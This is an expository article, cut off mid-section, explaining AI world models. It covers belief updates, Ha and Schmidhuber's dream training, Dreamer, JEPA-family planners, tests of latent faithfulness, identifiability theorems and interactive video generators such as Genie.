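# How AI world models represent surroundings, bodies and the reality of the physical world

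## What a world model is and what it has to represent

A world model is the part of an AI system that represents the system's surroundings and predicts how they will change, usually in response to the system's own actions. Robots and driving software use world models to compare possible actions before taking one. Engineers also use them for training, since a crash on a simulated street does less harm than a crash on a real one. The phrase entered machine learning around 1990, but the idea is older and comes from psychology. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether language models, which were not designed as simulators, contain something similar.

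### State, observation and action

An agent is any system that receives information and acts on it. One example is a robot with a single arm and a camera on its wrist, fetching a mug from a cupboard. Another is a program that uses a language model to repair a web service that has stopped responding. The program issues commands and receives text in return.

Both work in the same loop. The state is how the environment is at a given moment. For the robot, that is the position and speed of every object in the kitchen; for the program, it is every file, running process and network connection on the machines it can reach. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as one camera frame or forty lines of a log. An action changes the state, which produces a new observation, and the loop repeats. Textbooks call this a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). World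 Labs' essay *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) describes the state as complete in principle but never directly visible to any agent inside the world. The robot's camera can't see a mug behind a cupboard door, and the program's log may record that a process died but not why.

What is hidden includes three matters that are easy to run together. There are the surroundings: where the mug stands, which process is using up the memory. There is the agent's own equipment. The robot's arm has a length, a maximum load and perhaps a worn joint that stops two degrees short of every command; the program has an account with certain permissions and a limit on how much text it can take in at once. A robot can have the cupboard right and its own reach wrong. And there is the matter of whether the surroundings are real. Robots often train in physics simulators and developers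 test software agents on imitation servers, so the kitchen may be geometry in a computer's memory, and the web service a stand-in without a single customer. An accurate map of the room does not settle this, because a good simulator contains the same room. (Simulation awareness, a model's treating its surroundings as simulated, concerns only this last matter.)

The agent has no direct access to the state, so it relies on a latent state, the vector (a list of numbers) or set of tokens in which a model encodes what it has inferred about the state. A dynamics model predicts the next state, or latent state, from the current one and an action. A rollout chains these predictions, using each predicted state as the input to the next step. The robot's model can roll out "open the door, reach in, close the gripper" while the arm stays still, and any error in the prediction about the door carries over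 into the predictions about reaching and gripping. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds two supporting parts: a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an observation such as an image, and an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one latent state to the next.

### How a belief changes with evidence

An agent that has to act on incomplete information does better with a spread of possibilities than with a single guess. A belief state is a probability distribution over possible states, given everything observed and done so far. Suppose the current belief is b, the agent takes action a, and observation o arrives. The new probability of each possible state s′ is then

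b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term b(s) is the old probability that the environment was in state s. The dynamics model, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a turns s into s′. The sum covers every state the environment might have been in, because several of them might lead to s′, and it gives the predicted probability of s′ before the new observation. The observation model, P(o | s′), gives the probability of observation o if s′ were the true state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and a final division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

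For example, suppose the program believes there is a 90% chance that the service is down. It issues a restart, which brings the service back up 70% of the time if it was down and always leaves it up if it was already running. The predicted chance that the service is up is now 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. Then a test request times out. Requests always time out when the service is down, and a slow network makes them time out 10% of the time when it is up. Multiplying each prediction by the chance of a timeout gives 0.73 × 0.1 = 0.073 for "up" and 0.27 × 1 = 0.27 for "down". Dividing 0.073 by their sum, 0.343, gives a chance of about 21% that the service is up.

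*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, concludes that a rational planner should weigh the whole distribution of possible states, not only the likeliest one. An action can therefore be worth taking purely for the information it provides. For example, reading a log may be the best next command even though it repairs nothing.

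The formula also implies that if a real server and an imitation are equally likely to return a given text, reading that text doesn't change the odds that the server is real.

A whole kitchen has far too many possible states for anyone to compute the sum. Learned systems instead compress the history of observations and actions into a latent state, which is meant to keep whatever the full belief would have contributed to the next prediction. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined rollouts, does this. Joint-embedding models do too, but they predict abstract codes for what comes next rather than pixels.

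### Explicit and implicit world models

Engineers train an explicit world model to predict an environment. Researchers infer an implicit world model from the behaviour of a system trained for something else, or from its activations, which are the numbers that a network's units take on as it processes an input. The usual example is the language model inside the software agent. It was trained to predict the next word, but it may also have learned to track which files exist after a series of commands, since that would help it predict the next directory listing.

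An agent's behaviour is ambiguous evidence of whether it has a world model. If an agent correctly lists the files that remain after twenty commands, it may have tracked each change, or it may have copied the last listing on the screen and removed one name.

A probe is a small model trained to read a given quantity from another model's activations. Researchers run the language model on many command histories for which they know the right answer, such as whether a file still exists. They record the activations, fit the probe on some of the histories and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the held-out histories shows that the activations carry the information in a form that this kind of probe can extract. However, a powerful probe may work out the answer itself rather than read it from the activations. A large enough network can find a mug in raw camera pixels, for example, but that doesn't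 show that the pixels represent mugs. Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes, often a single weighted sum, and compare the result with what the same kind of probe gets from an untrained network. A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be there in a form too complex for the probe to read.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found. A person can judge how hard a computer's processor is working from the pitch of its fan, even though no program on the machine uses that sound. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the activations so that the probe reads "deleted", change as little else as possible, and see whether the agent's next command changes accordingly. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using the information.

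Surveys of the field differ somewhat on how much of a world model language models have. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) count the world knowledge of language models among the field's milestones, but also write that these models generally lack persistent representations of the world's state. The two statements are compatible, because a system can hold many facts about kitchens and still lose track of a particular mug.

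### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the idea of a world model its classic form in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He described thought as translating outside events into symbols, working on those symbols to arrive at others, and translating the results back into events. His favourite example of a machine that works this way was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the same way as the tide. According to Craik, an organism with a small-scale model "of external reality and of its own possible actions" in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. Such a model covers both the organism's surroundings and its body. Craik deliberately set aside the question of whether the physical world is real, and opened the chapter by taking its existence for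 granted.

In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the scheme into neural networks. Zidan and colleagues describe an early design of his as a controller with an extra module, the "world model", which learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Brooks made the best-known objection the same year. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued from work on mobile robots that the world is its own best model, since a robot that can look again has no need to store a description and keep it up to date. This is a good argument when the thing is in view and looking takes little effort. It is weaker for the inside of a closed cupboard, and weakest for irreversible actions. The software agent cannot safely find out what deleting the customer database would do by trying it. Craik had made the same point with bridges, which engineers design in advance so that they don't have to test each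 one by sending a train across.

The modern line of work starts with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes an agent made of three separately trained parts. For a car-racing game, a vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network took those numbers, the action and its own running memory, and predicted a probability distribution over the next 32 numbers. A controller with 867 parameters chose the steering. The first two parts learned from 10,000 runs of random driving and never received the score. With the vision code alone, the agent wobbled and averaged 632 ± 251 points over 100 trials; a slightly larger controller raised that to 788 ± 141. When the original controller also received the memory network's internal state, the average was 906 ± 21, above the 900 needed to solve the game. This is better evidence that the agent used the predictive information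 than a successful probe would be, because adding that information improved the steering.

In their other experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber used a shooting game where the player must dodge fireballs. They trained the controller entirely inside the memory network's predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the actual game. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and 750 counts as solving the task. A setting called temperature controlled how random the dream was.

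| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller was nearly perfect in the dream but no better than random play (210 ± 108) in the actual game. The monsters in that dream never fired. In other early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that made half-formed fireballs vanish, because the memory network predicted such situations wrongly. More randomness made these errors harder to exploit, but too much made the dream too hard to learn from. The gap between dream and actual scores in the top row matters a lot, but the exact optimum at 1.15 deserves little weight because the spreads are wide and the game is simple. Craik had warned that any working model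 is an analogy and must break down somewhere, and an optimiser trained inside the model is rewarded for finding where it does.

### A disputed term

There is no agreed definition of a world model. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes three. NVIDIA's covers systems that learn an environment's dynamics and generate video. A narrower definition requires the video to depend on actions. Danijar Hafner and colleagues, who built Dreamer, use the term for models that predict latent states. World Labs instead classifies world models by their output, into renderers, which produce observations, simulators, which produce states, and planners, which produce actions.

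Definitions of a world model differ on whether to include a video generator that takes one text prompt and returns a clip. NVIDIA's usage includes it if it has learned how things move, and World Labs would class it as a renderer. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) requires a true world model to also respond to actions in real time and keep a persistent memory, which excludes the generator. *WorldFoundry* (2026) likewise requires a state that new observations update and futures that depend on actions. Definitions also differ on planners, which World Labs counts as world models. Chu and colleagues instead treat the policy, the rule that picks the action, as separate from the world model it uses.

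The Shanghai team objects that classifying world models by their outputs leaves the internal model undefined, since one representation could produce pixels, states or actions on request. It defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. Read literally, this definition rules out a world model for the software agent, which has no physical surroundings to represent. But *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also offers a looser test, which requires an internal representation of state, a model of how that state changes, and predictions that can be checked. A model of a file system could pass it. A September survey of 322 sources, also called *World Models* (2026), proposes a similar "functional contract" in which the model maintains state relevant to its user, predicts the results of permitted interventions, and makes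 those predictions available for choice. Such definitions are useful because an impressive system can fail to meet them.

Chu and colleagues, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, replace the yes-or-no question with a grid. One axis is capability. A Predictor accurately predicts one step. A Simulator produces rollouts that stay coherent over many steps, change sensibly when the action changes, and obey the rules of the domain. These requirements are independent, so a model can generate a coherent future that ignores what the agent did. An Evolver revises its own model when predictions keep failing, which requires it to trace the failure to a cause, store a lasting fix, and test the fix before relying on it.

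The other axis is the kind of law that governs the domain, which mostly affects how people can detect mistakes. In the physical domain, a physics engine can flag a mug that passes through a shelf. In the digital domain, where the software agent works, people can run the command and compare its output with the prediction. Social predictions are harder to check because people's beliefs about a situation alter the situation. In the scientific domain, the laws are partly unknown, so only measurement can test a prediction. This axis has no separate category for the agent's body, and the limits of an arm fall under physical law.

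The dispute over the term rests on an older one about what makes a representation good. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) contrasts a realist view, on which a world model should match the one true structure of reality, with a pragmatist view, on which it should capture the differences that matter for the system's goals. On the pragmatist view, a hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is, but not individual particles. Bats and bees would have models that agree where their ways of life overlap and differ elsewhere, and neither model would be more correct. By the same standard, the robot's model should include the mug's handle but can leave out the grain of the cupboard door. It should also represent whether the kitchen is real whenever that affects what the robot should do, which it often will, because dropping a mug in a simulator does no real damage.

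## How physical surroundings are encoded in compact learned states

A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, few of which matter to a robot lifting a mug. Dreamer and joint-embedding models both compress such frames into a latent state and predict how that state will change. Dreamer trains the state to contain enough information to reconstruct the frame, while joint-embedding models only train it to be predictable from the previous state and to vary from frame to frame, which is harder to achieve.

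### Dreamer's recurrent state-space model

Dreamer splits the latent state in two. One part is a deterministic memory, h, which the network computes from the past without any randomness. The other is a stochastic latent, z, which the network draws from a probability distribution. Engineers call the whole design a recurrent state-space model (RSSM). Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes the general scheme as four operations, where x is the observation, a is the action and "~" means "drawn from":

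1. Update the memory: hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
2. Predict the latent before the observation: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
3. Correct it after the observation: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
4. Redraw the observation: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Suppose the robot's gripper brushes the mug while the arm blocks the camera. The memory update carries forward the mug's place on the shelf, even though the mug is hidden. The prediction might then give a 90% chance that the mug is still standing and a 10% chance that it has tipped over. After the arm moves away, the correction uses a new frame to change those chances to 20% and 80%. The decoder then redraws the frame from the memory and the corrected latent.

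Dreamer's prediction and correction steps serve the same purposes as the two halves of the belief formula. However, its encoder network learns to output the corrected distribution directly, without calculating how well each possible state explains the observation, so the result may differ from what Bayes' rule would give.

The random draws let the model produce more than one possible future. Without them, its best single guess about a mug that either tips or doesn't may be a blur between the two. The memory helps the model retain facts like "there is a mug behind the door", which would soon get lost if everything it remembers had to pass through a new random draw at every step.

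Leaving out the weights on each term, the training loss for one time step is

L = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the frame badly. The next two are large when the model badly predicts the reward r and the value c, which records whether the episode continues. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists both among DreamerV3's predictions. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a simplified version of the loss with only the frame and KL terms, which have the most influence on the latent state.

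For the mug, the KL term is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1), or about 1.36 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Training can lower this number by improving the prediction, as intended, or by making the encoder ignore the frame and copy the prediction, which would bring the term to zero but make the latent useless. The frame term discourages the second outcome, because a decoder can't reconstruct a tipped mug from a latent that doesn't encode the tipping.

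Later versions of Dreamer added more protection. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 replaced the Gaussian latent with a set of categorical variables and introduced KL balancing, which scales the two sides of the KL term separately so that the prediction learns to match the corrected latent. In DreamerV3, KL losses below 1 nat also have no effect on training, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). The 1.36 nats from the tipped mug would still drive learning. If the frame had only moved the chances from 90% to 97%, the divergence would be about 0.04 nats, too small for the KL losses to change the network.

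To learn behaviour, Dreamer runs the memory update and the prediction without the correction, using ẑ in place of z. The controller trains on these imagined sequences of latent states, without pixels. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, in *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, report that one configuration of Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. This is strong evidence that the latent state is useful for control, but much weaker evidence that it is accurate.

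### Predicting representations instead of pixels

Dreamer's image reconstruction loss counts every pixel. If a tree is moving outside a kitchen window, its leaves may cover more pixels than the handle of the mug a robot has to grasp. The model will use capacity to represent the leaves, even though their motion is unpredictable and irrelevant to the robot's task.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder. An encoder E maps the current observation to a latent state zₜ and the next observation to zₜ₊₁, and a predictor F estimates zₜ₊₁ from zₜ and the action aₜ. The loss is the squared distance ‖F(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖². Since the error gradients pass through the encoder as well as the predictor, training favours features that the predictor can forecast, and the latent state can omit unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves.

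A JEPA can reach a prediction loss of zero if its encoder maps every frame to the same vector. This is called collapse, and training has to include something to prevent it. Some designs use a separate target encoder to produce the states the model learns to predict. LeWM (short for LeWorldModel, 2026), by Lucas Maes, Yann LeCun and colleagues, instead uses a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the latent states of a batch of frames towards an isotropic Gaussian, a round cloud with the same spread in every direction. This discourages collapse because identical states have no spread.

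TD-MPC2 is another widely used world model. Unlike Dreamer, it doesn't reconstruct pixels, but it does learn from reward, so its latent state depends on the task. LeWM uses neither pixels nor reward as a target.

Latent states can form the round cloud that SIGReg favours and still encode the wrong things. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) found this in *H-JEPA* when they trained LeWM on DROID, a dataset of videos of people remotely operating robot arms. The room, lighting and objects change with every episode. Within an episode, the background is easy to predict and the arm is not, so the encoder recorded which room the video showed and discarded the robot, and planning on DROID did not work. SIGReg did not penalise this because the latent states still varied from video to video. On DROID, 75% of the variance in the latent states lay between episodes, compared with 28% in a simulated dataset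 of picking up and placing a cube, where the scene barely changes.

Adding an inverse-dynamics loss fixed the problem. This loss trains the model to infer the action from two consecutive latent states, which it can't do if the encoder has discarded information about the arm. With the new term, LeWM became a strong baseline on the same data. The latent state came to include the robot only because training required the model to account for the robot's own movements.

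### Planning with V-JEPA 2 and with hierarchies

Meta first trained the encoder of V-JEPA 2 (2025) on video without action data. It then froze the encoder and trained V-JEPA 2-AC, a predictor that takes actions as input, on robot recordings from DROID. The predictor has 24 layers and about 300 million parameters, according to *vjepa2-hwm*, an independent project that builds on its code.

To move a robot arm, the system receives a picture of the desired result, such as the mug on the table. It encodes the current frame and the goal picture, proposes many short sequences of actions, and predicts the latent states each sequence would produce. It scores each sequence by the distance between its final predicted state and the goal's latent state. The system then refines the best candidates, carries out the beginning of the best sequence, encodes the new frame and plans again. This loop is called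 model-predictive control, and it requires no reward or practice on the particular task.

The scoring works as long as each step in the right direction makes the scene look more like the goal. This often fails in pick-and-place, because the arm must first move to the cupboard, away from where it appears in the goal picture. HWM, a planner from April 2026, adds a slower predictor to handle this, which supplies intermediate states as targets for the fast one. Given only the final picture, HWM completed 70% of pick-and-place attempts on a real robot, while the single-level world model completed none. In the *vjepa2-hwm* version, the slow predictor forecasts a point between a quarter of a second and four seconds ahead.

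HWM's two predictors share one latent space, whereas each level of H-JEPA has its own. Zhang and colleagues developed H-JEPA at New York University and AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence, LeCun's Paris company). Each higher level has its own encoder and SIGReg penalty, takes the latent states of the level below as input, and predicts steps that cover twice as much time. The top level plans towards the goal, and its first predicted state becomes the target for the level below. This repeats down to the bottom level, which outputs motor commands.

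The main test was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze using a view from above. LeWM, which is H-JEPA's bottom level alone, succeeded 18% of the time. Three levels succeeded 73% of the time with less computation, and four levels succeeded 63% of the time. *CriticJEPA* (2026) later ran three pretrained H-JEPA models as a baseline and reported success rates of 67.6% and 74.7% on its two sets of AntMaze tasks, so H-JEPA's result seems to hold up.

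The hierarchy may help because it cuts a long task into short ones, or because the upper latent spaces give a better measure of distance. In the bottom space, nearly every place in the maze is equally far from the goal, while in the upper spaces the distance shrinks smoothly along the corridors. Zhang and colleagues tested the two explanations separately. When they kept the bottom-level planner of the three-level model and changed only the space in which it measured distance, the best success rate was 22%. HWM, which cuts up the task but keeps a single latent space, got a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate at the same depth. Neither approach alone came close to the 73% that H-JEPA reached by combining them.

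The upper levels, which predict further ahead, discard details that are hard to predict at that range. Probes recovered the ant's position accurately at every level, but its leg pose was harder to recover at higher levels. The legs swing back and forth many times while the body drifts along a corridor, so their position a few seconds ahead is nearly unpredictable. How much the levels discard depends on the data. They discarded little in the manipulation datasets, where the speeds of the fast and slow parts of the scene differ by less than a factor of two.

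There are also tasks where the hierarchy fails. In Push-T, which involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, two levels did at least as well as LeWM but three did badly. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, because Push-T episodes are short and the three-level model could use only 58% of the transitions that LeWM saw. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) found that four levels succeeded at most 1.2% of the time with any planner, and offers a different explanation: a single top-level step then covers 40 of the episode's 80 time steps, which is far too coarse for a task that depends on brief contacts. Both could be true. (A four-level model could use only 14% of the transitions.)

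The evidence for H-JEPA on real robots is weaker than the evidence for HWM. DROID has no simulator, so Zhang and colleagues compared the gripper's planned path with the path the human operator took. Adding a second level improved the match, but they did not run the plans on a physical arm. They name closed-loop control of a real robot as the next step.

Models can also plan further ahead without stacking levels. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) lets the planner search over learned skills, which are compressed sequences of actions. With raw actions, LeWM and two similar models reached AntMaze goals one cell away but almost never reached goals two cells away. With skills, they succeeded 71–90% of the time at one cell and 3–11% at four. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single model to predict the next latent state and propose actions, and reports 46.2% on long tasks, up from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs.

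### Testing whether the latent state matches the world

All of these are success rates, and an agent can succeed with a poor model, so it helps to test the model's predictions directly.

Psychologists test infants' understanding of physics without words or actions. They show an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts, and check whether the infant looks at it longer than at a possible version. The same violation-of-expectation test can be used on a JEPA, with the distance between its predicted and actual latent states in place of looking time. The model passes if the impossible clip produces the larger error. Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues (2025) tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, on three collections of such tests, IntPhys, GRASP and InfLevel, and concluded that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges from self-supervised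 training on natural video.

That result about objects is interesting, but the test is fairly easy. The model only has to rank two clips, which it can do correctly even if its predictions would drift badly when chained together. It also takes no action, whereas a robot has to predict how the mug will move depending on where it pushes.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set a stricter standard. Let s be the true state, f(s, a) the true next state after action a, r(s) the latent state that the model infers from what it observes, and f̂ the model's learned dynamics. They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

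- **Dynamics equivariance:** f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action. Encoding the kitchen and then predicting the push gives the same latent state as pushing the mug and then encoding the kitchen.
- **State sufficiency:** r is injective, meaning that two different states never get the same latent state.

A learned state must retain information about the surroundings as well as meet the equivariance condition. A collapsed model that maps every kitchen to the same vector meets the condition perfectly, because its predictions and encodings always agree, but the vector contains no information about the kitchen.

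To measure equivariance, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency (LRC). The model encodes the start of an episode and then predicts H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. They compare this prediction, ẑ_H, with z_H, the latent state that the model infers when it gets to see what actually happened:

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

R² is the share of the variation between episodes that the prediction accounts for. It is 100% for an exact prediction, 0% for one that does no better than always guessing the average over all episodes, and negative for anything worse. State sufficiency is tested by training probes to predict each physical quantity from the latent state. A good probe result supports injectivity but can't prove it.

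Before testing any learned model, they checked that these measures detect different faults by adding noise to a perfect simulator of a cart balancing a pole. With noise in the dynamics, LRC and reward fell together, but the probes still read the state perfectly. With noise in the encoder, LRC collapsed, but the probes still did well and the reward could stay high. Probe results are the usual evidence for a world model inside a network, but on their own they can completely fail to reveal broken dynamics.

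The main study covered DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM in three small simulated worlds. Pendulum requires swinging a pole upright, CartPole requires doing so by moving a cart beneath the pole, and Reacher requires touching a target with a two-jointed arm. The true state of each world consists of three to six numbers. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained each model separately on those numbers and on rendered images, with four random seeds each, and measured LRC on 1,000 new episodes of random movement for each world. They deliberately chose easy worlds because a model that can't learn the dynamics of a pole on a cart is unlikely to learn those of a more complex setting, such as a kitchen.

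Some of the CartPole results are below. In the last two rows, the model saw a single image and the true velocities at the start of the rollout.

| Model and input | LRC at 10 steps | LRC at 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
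| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

In the last two rows, TD-MPC2 kept the pole up almost as well as it did with the true state, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were nearly useless. LeWM predicted those 30 steps well but failed the task.

Both results have plausible explanations. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 learn a controller together with the model, and that controller may have found shortcuts or learned things the dynamics model didn't. It also gets a new observation at every step, so it rarely relies on a long prediction. LeWM has no learned controller and depends entirely on planning with its rollouts, and swinging up a pole takes longer than 30 steps. LeWM on the true state is the exception in the study, with nearly perfect consistency and a good reward. The abstract's claim that no model solved its task by faithful modelling does not account for this case.

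With images, all three models' predictions went wrong within 30 steps, less than a second of simulated time. This is partly because a single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the model must infer velocity from several frames. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider express the probes' errors as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. For positions, the error was 0–7% in most conditions, with little difference between images and true states. For velocities, it was 3–22%, and the models trained on images did clearly worse. Cutting TD-MPC2 and LeWM down to one frame raised the velocity error to about 130%, worse than the shuffled control. Supplying the true velocities lowered it to 1–2% and made both models' rollouts much better, but did not improve DreamerV3's.

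Velocity is only part of the explanation. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWM the complete true state of CartPole after passing it through up to three layers of reversible scrambling, which removed no information. LeWM still solved the task with one layer but failed with two, where the error in reading positions rose from about 0.5% to more than 1.5%. An awkward format can be enough to stop the model from learning the dynamics, even when the input contains everything it needs.

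Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model. They don't claim that every latent world model fails this way. The study covers three model families in simple, deterministic worlds and leaves open what happens with randomness, hidden objects or a much larger state.

Their definition also implies an answer to the older dispute about what makes a representation good. It requires injectivity, so any lost detail counts as a fault. By this standard, H-JEPA's upper levels are unfaithful because they lose the ant's leg pose, even though losing it improves planning. A pragmatist would say that the standard is wrong for upper levels. That seems right, but it doesn't excuse the errors in TD-MPC2's rollouts, which were wrong about the pole the agent was trying to balance.

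### What identifiability theorems guarantee

Experiments like these show what particular models learned, while identifiability theorems describe what a training objective would produce if training went perfectly. A latent state is identifiable if every optimal solution matches the true state, up to some known ambiguity such as a rotation.

David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero (2026) proved a theorem of this kind for LeJEPA, the combination of latent prediction and SIGReg on which LeWM builds. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, restate it. Suppose the true state z has d independent coordinates, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and changes according to

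z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the world changes. The model sees only some complicated function of z, such as an image. Let h(z) be the latent state that the encoder ends up with, and require it to be a standard Gaussian too. Then the average squared change in the latent state from one moment to the next, E‖h(z⁺) − h(z)‖², is at least 2(1 − ρ)d, and it reaches that minimum only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

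Nonlinear features of a coordinate change faster than linear ones. Suppose a coordinate z has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between consecutive moments. A feature proportional to z has the same correlation, which gives a loss of 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. A feature based on z², at the same scale, has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 and a loss of 0.38. Features based on higher powers have even higher losses. An encoder that minimises the loss therefore has to undo any distortion the camera introduced and recover the original coordinates.

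These assumptions are demanding. The theorem concerns the exact minimum with unlimited data, and a mug that is either inside or outside a cupboard doesn't have a Gaussian position. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that, within a broad class of worlds, the guarantee holds only for the Gaussian distribution. It also describes an experiment with images of a simulated two-jointed arm, in which the latent state recovered the true joint angles with an R² of about 0.95 when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly. R² never exceeded 0.5 when the data came from an agent pursuing a goal, which kept the arm in a narrow range of positions. Most robot recordings are like this goal-driven data, because people record robots performing tasks.

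The leftover rotation also matters. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without touching a nearby knife. After a rotation, a single latent number may mix the positions of the cup and the knife, so changing it moves both. No penalty on the distribution can detect this, because rotating a round cloud leaves it unchanged. Zheng and colleagues prove that the individual coordinates can be recovered, up to their order and sign, if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects don't happen to cancel out. Their method searches for the rotation in which each latent number influences as few observed variables as possible, and it works on models that are already trained.

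*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to actions. It models the next state as z⁺ = Az + Ba + noise, where A describes how the state z changes by itself and B describes the effect of the action a. Recovering the state requires roughly the same condition as before, that the true coordinates are more predictable than any nonlinear distortion of them. Recovering the effect of actions also requires that actions still vary once the state is known.

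Suppose the true rule is z⁺ = 0.9z + 0.4a plus noise, where z is the latent state, a is the action and z⁺ is the next state. If the robot in the recordings always chose a = −0.5z, then 0.9z + 0.4a equals 0.7z in every example. A model that learned z⁺ = 0.7z, with no effect from actions, would predict the recordings as well as the true rule. Even if its latent state were perfect, the model would be useless for choosing an action because it would predict the same next state for all of them.

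The theorem requires only a little variation in the robot's actions, but that may not be enough in practice. If the actions vary around the robot's habit with a variance of only 0.01, a mistake about what actions do adds a hundred times less squared error on the training data than when a planner considers an action one unit away from the habit. A model with an average squared error of 0.001 in training can therefore have a squared error of 0.1 in planning. Variation in actions is likely to be smallest in recordings of skilled operators, who tend to act the same way whenever they see the same scene.

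## How video-generating models represent physical scenes

A model that generates video outputs the picture itself, so it has to keep drawing details such as the leaves outside a kitchen window, which a JEPA can omit from its latent state. That makes the model a renderer in the classification used by World Labs, the company Fei-Fei Li co-founded. Much of the debate about video models is over whether a renderer that draws a mug correctly from every side and after every knock must also contain a simulator that represents the mug's position and weight.

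### From frames to tokens and back

Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known interactive video generators. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, describe a model that turns a text prompt into a scene a person can walk through, at 24 frames per second and a resolution of 720p. A frame of that size holds about 2.8 million colour values, which makes 66 million numbers for every second of video. Predicting them directly would be very slow, so models of this kind usually split the work:

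1. A tokenizer compresses each frame into a much smaller grid of numbers or tokens.
2. A dynamics model predicts the next grid from the earlier grids and the latest action.
3. A decoder turns the predicted grid back into a frame.

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in the previous model. Its dynamics model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a causal mask that stops it from using later frames to predict earlier ones. It produces each grid by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. When a player presses W to walk towards the kitchen counter, the dynamics model produces a grid in which the counter is slightly nearer. The decoder renders this grid, and the model adds it to the history it uses to predict the next one.

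Two consecutive frames look so alike that a model can predict well while almost ignoring the action. Genie 2 counters this with classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, the network makes two estimates of the noise at each step, ε(a) with the action and ε(∅) without it, and combines them as

ε(∅) + w · [ε(a) − ε(∅)]

With w = 1, this is the ordinary prediction. A larger w exaggerates the difference the action makes, so the controls respond more clearly. This is useful in a game but a reason for caution with a robot, because engineers choose w to make the controls work well, and at that value the predicted mug may not move the same distance as it would under a real push.

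### Learning the controls from unlabelled video

Most video shows the results of actions without any record of the actions. The first Genie model did not need that record. In *Genie* (2024), Jake Bruce and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained it on about 30,000 hours of footage from two-dimensional platform games, with no information about which buttons the players had pressed.

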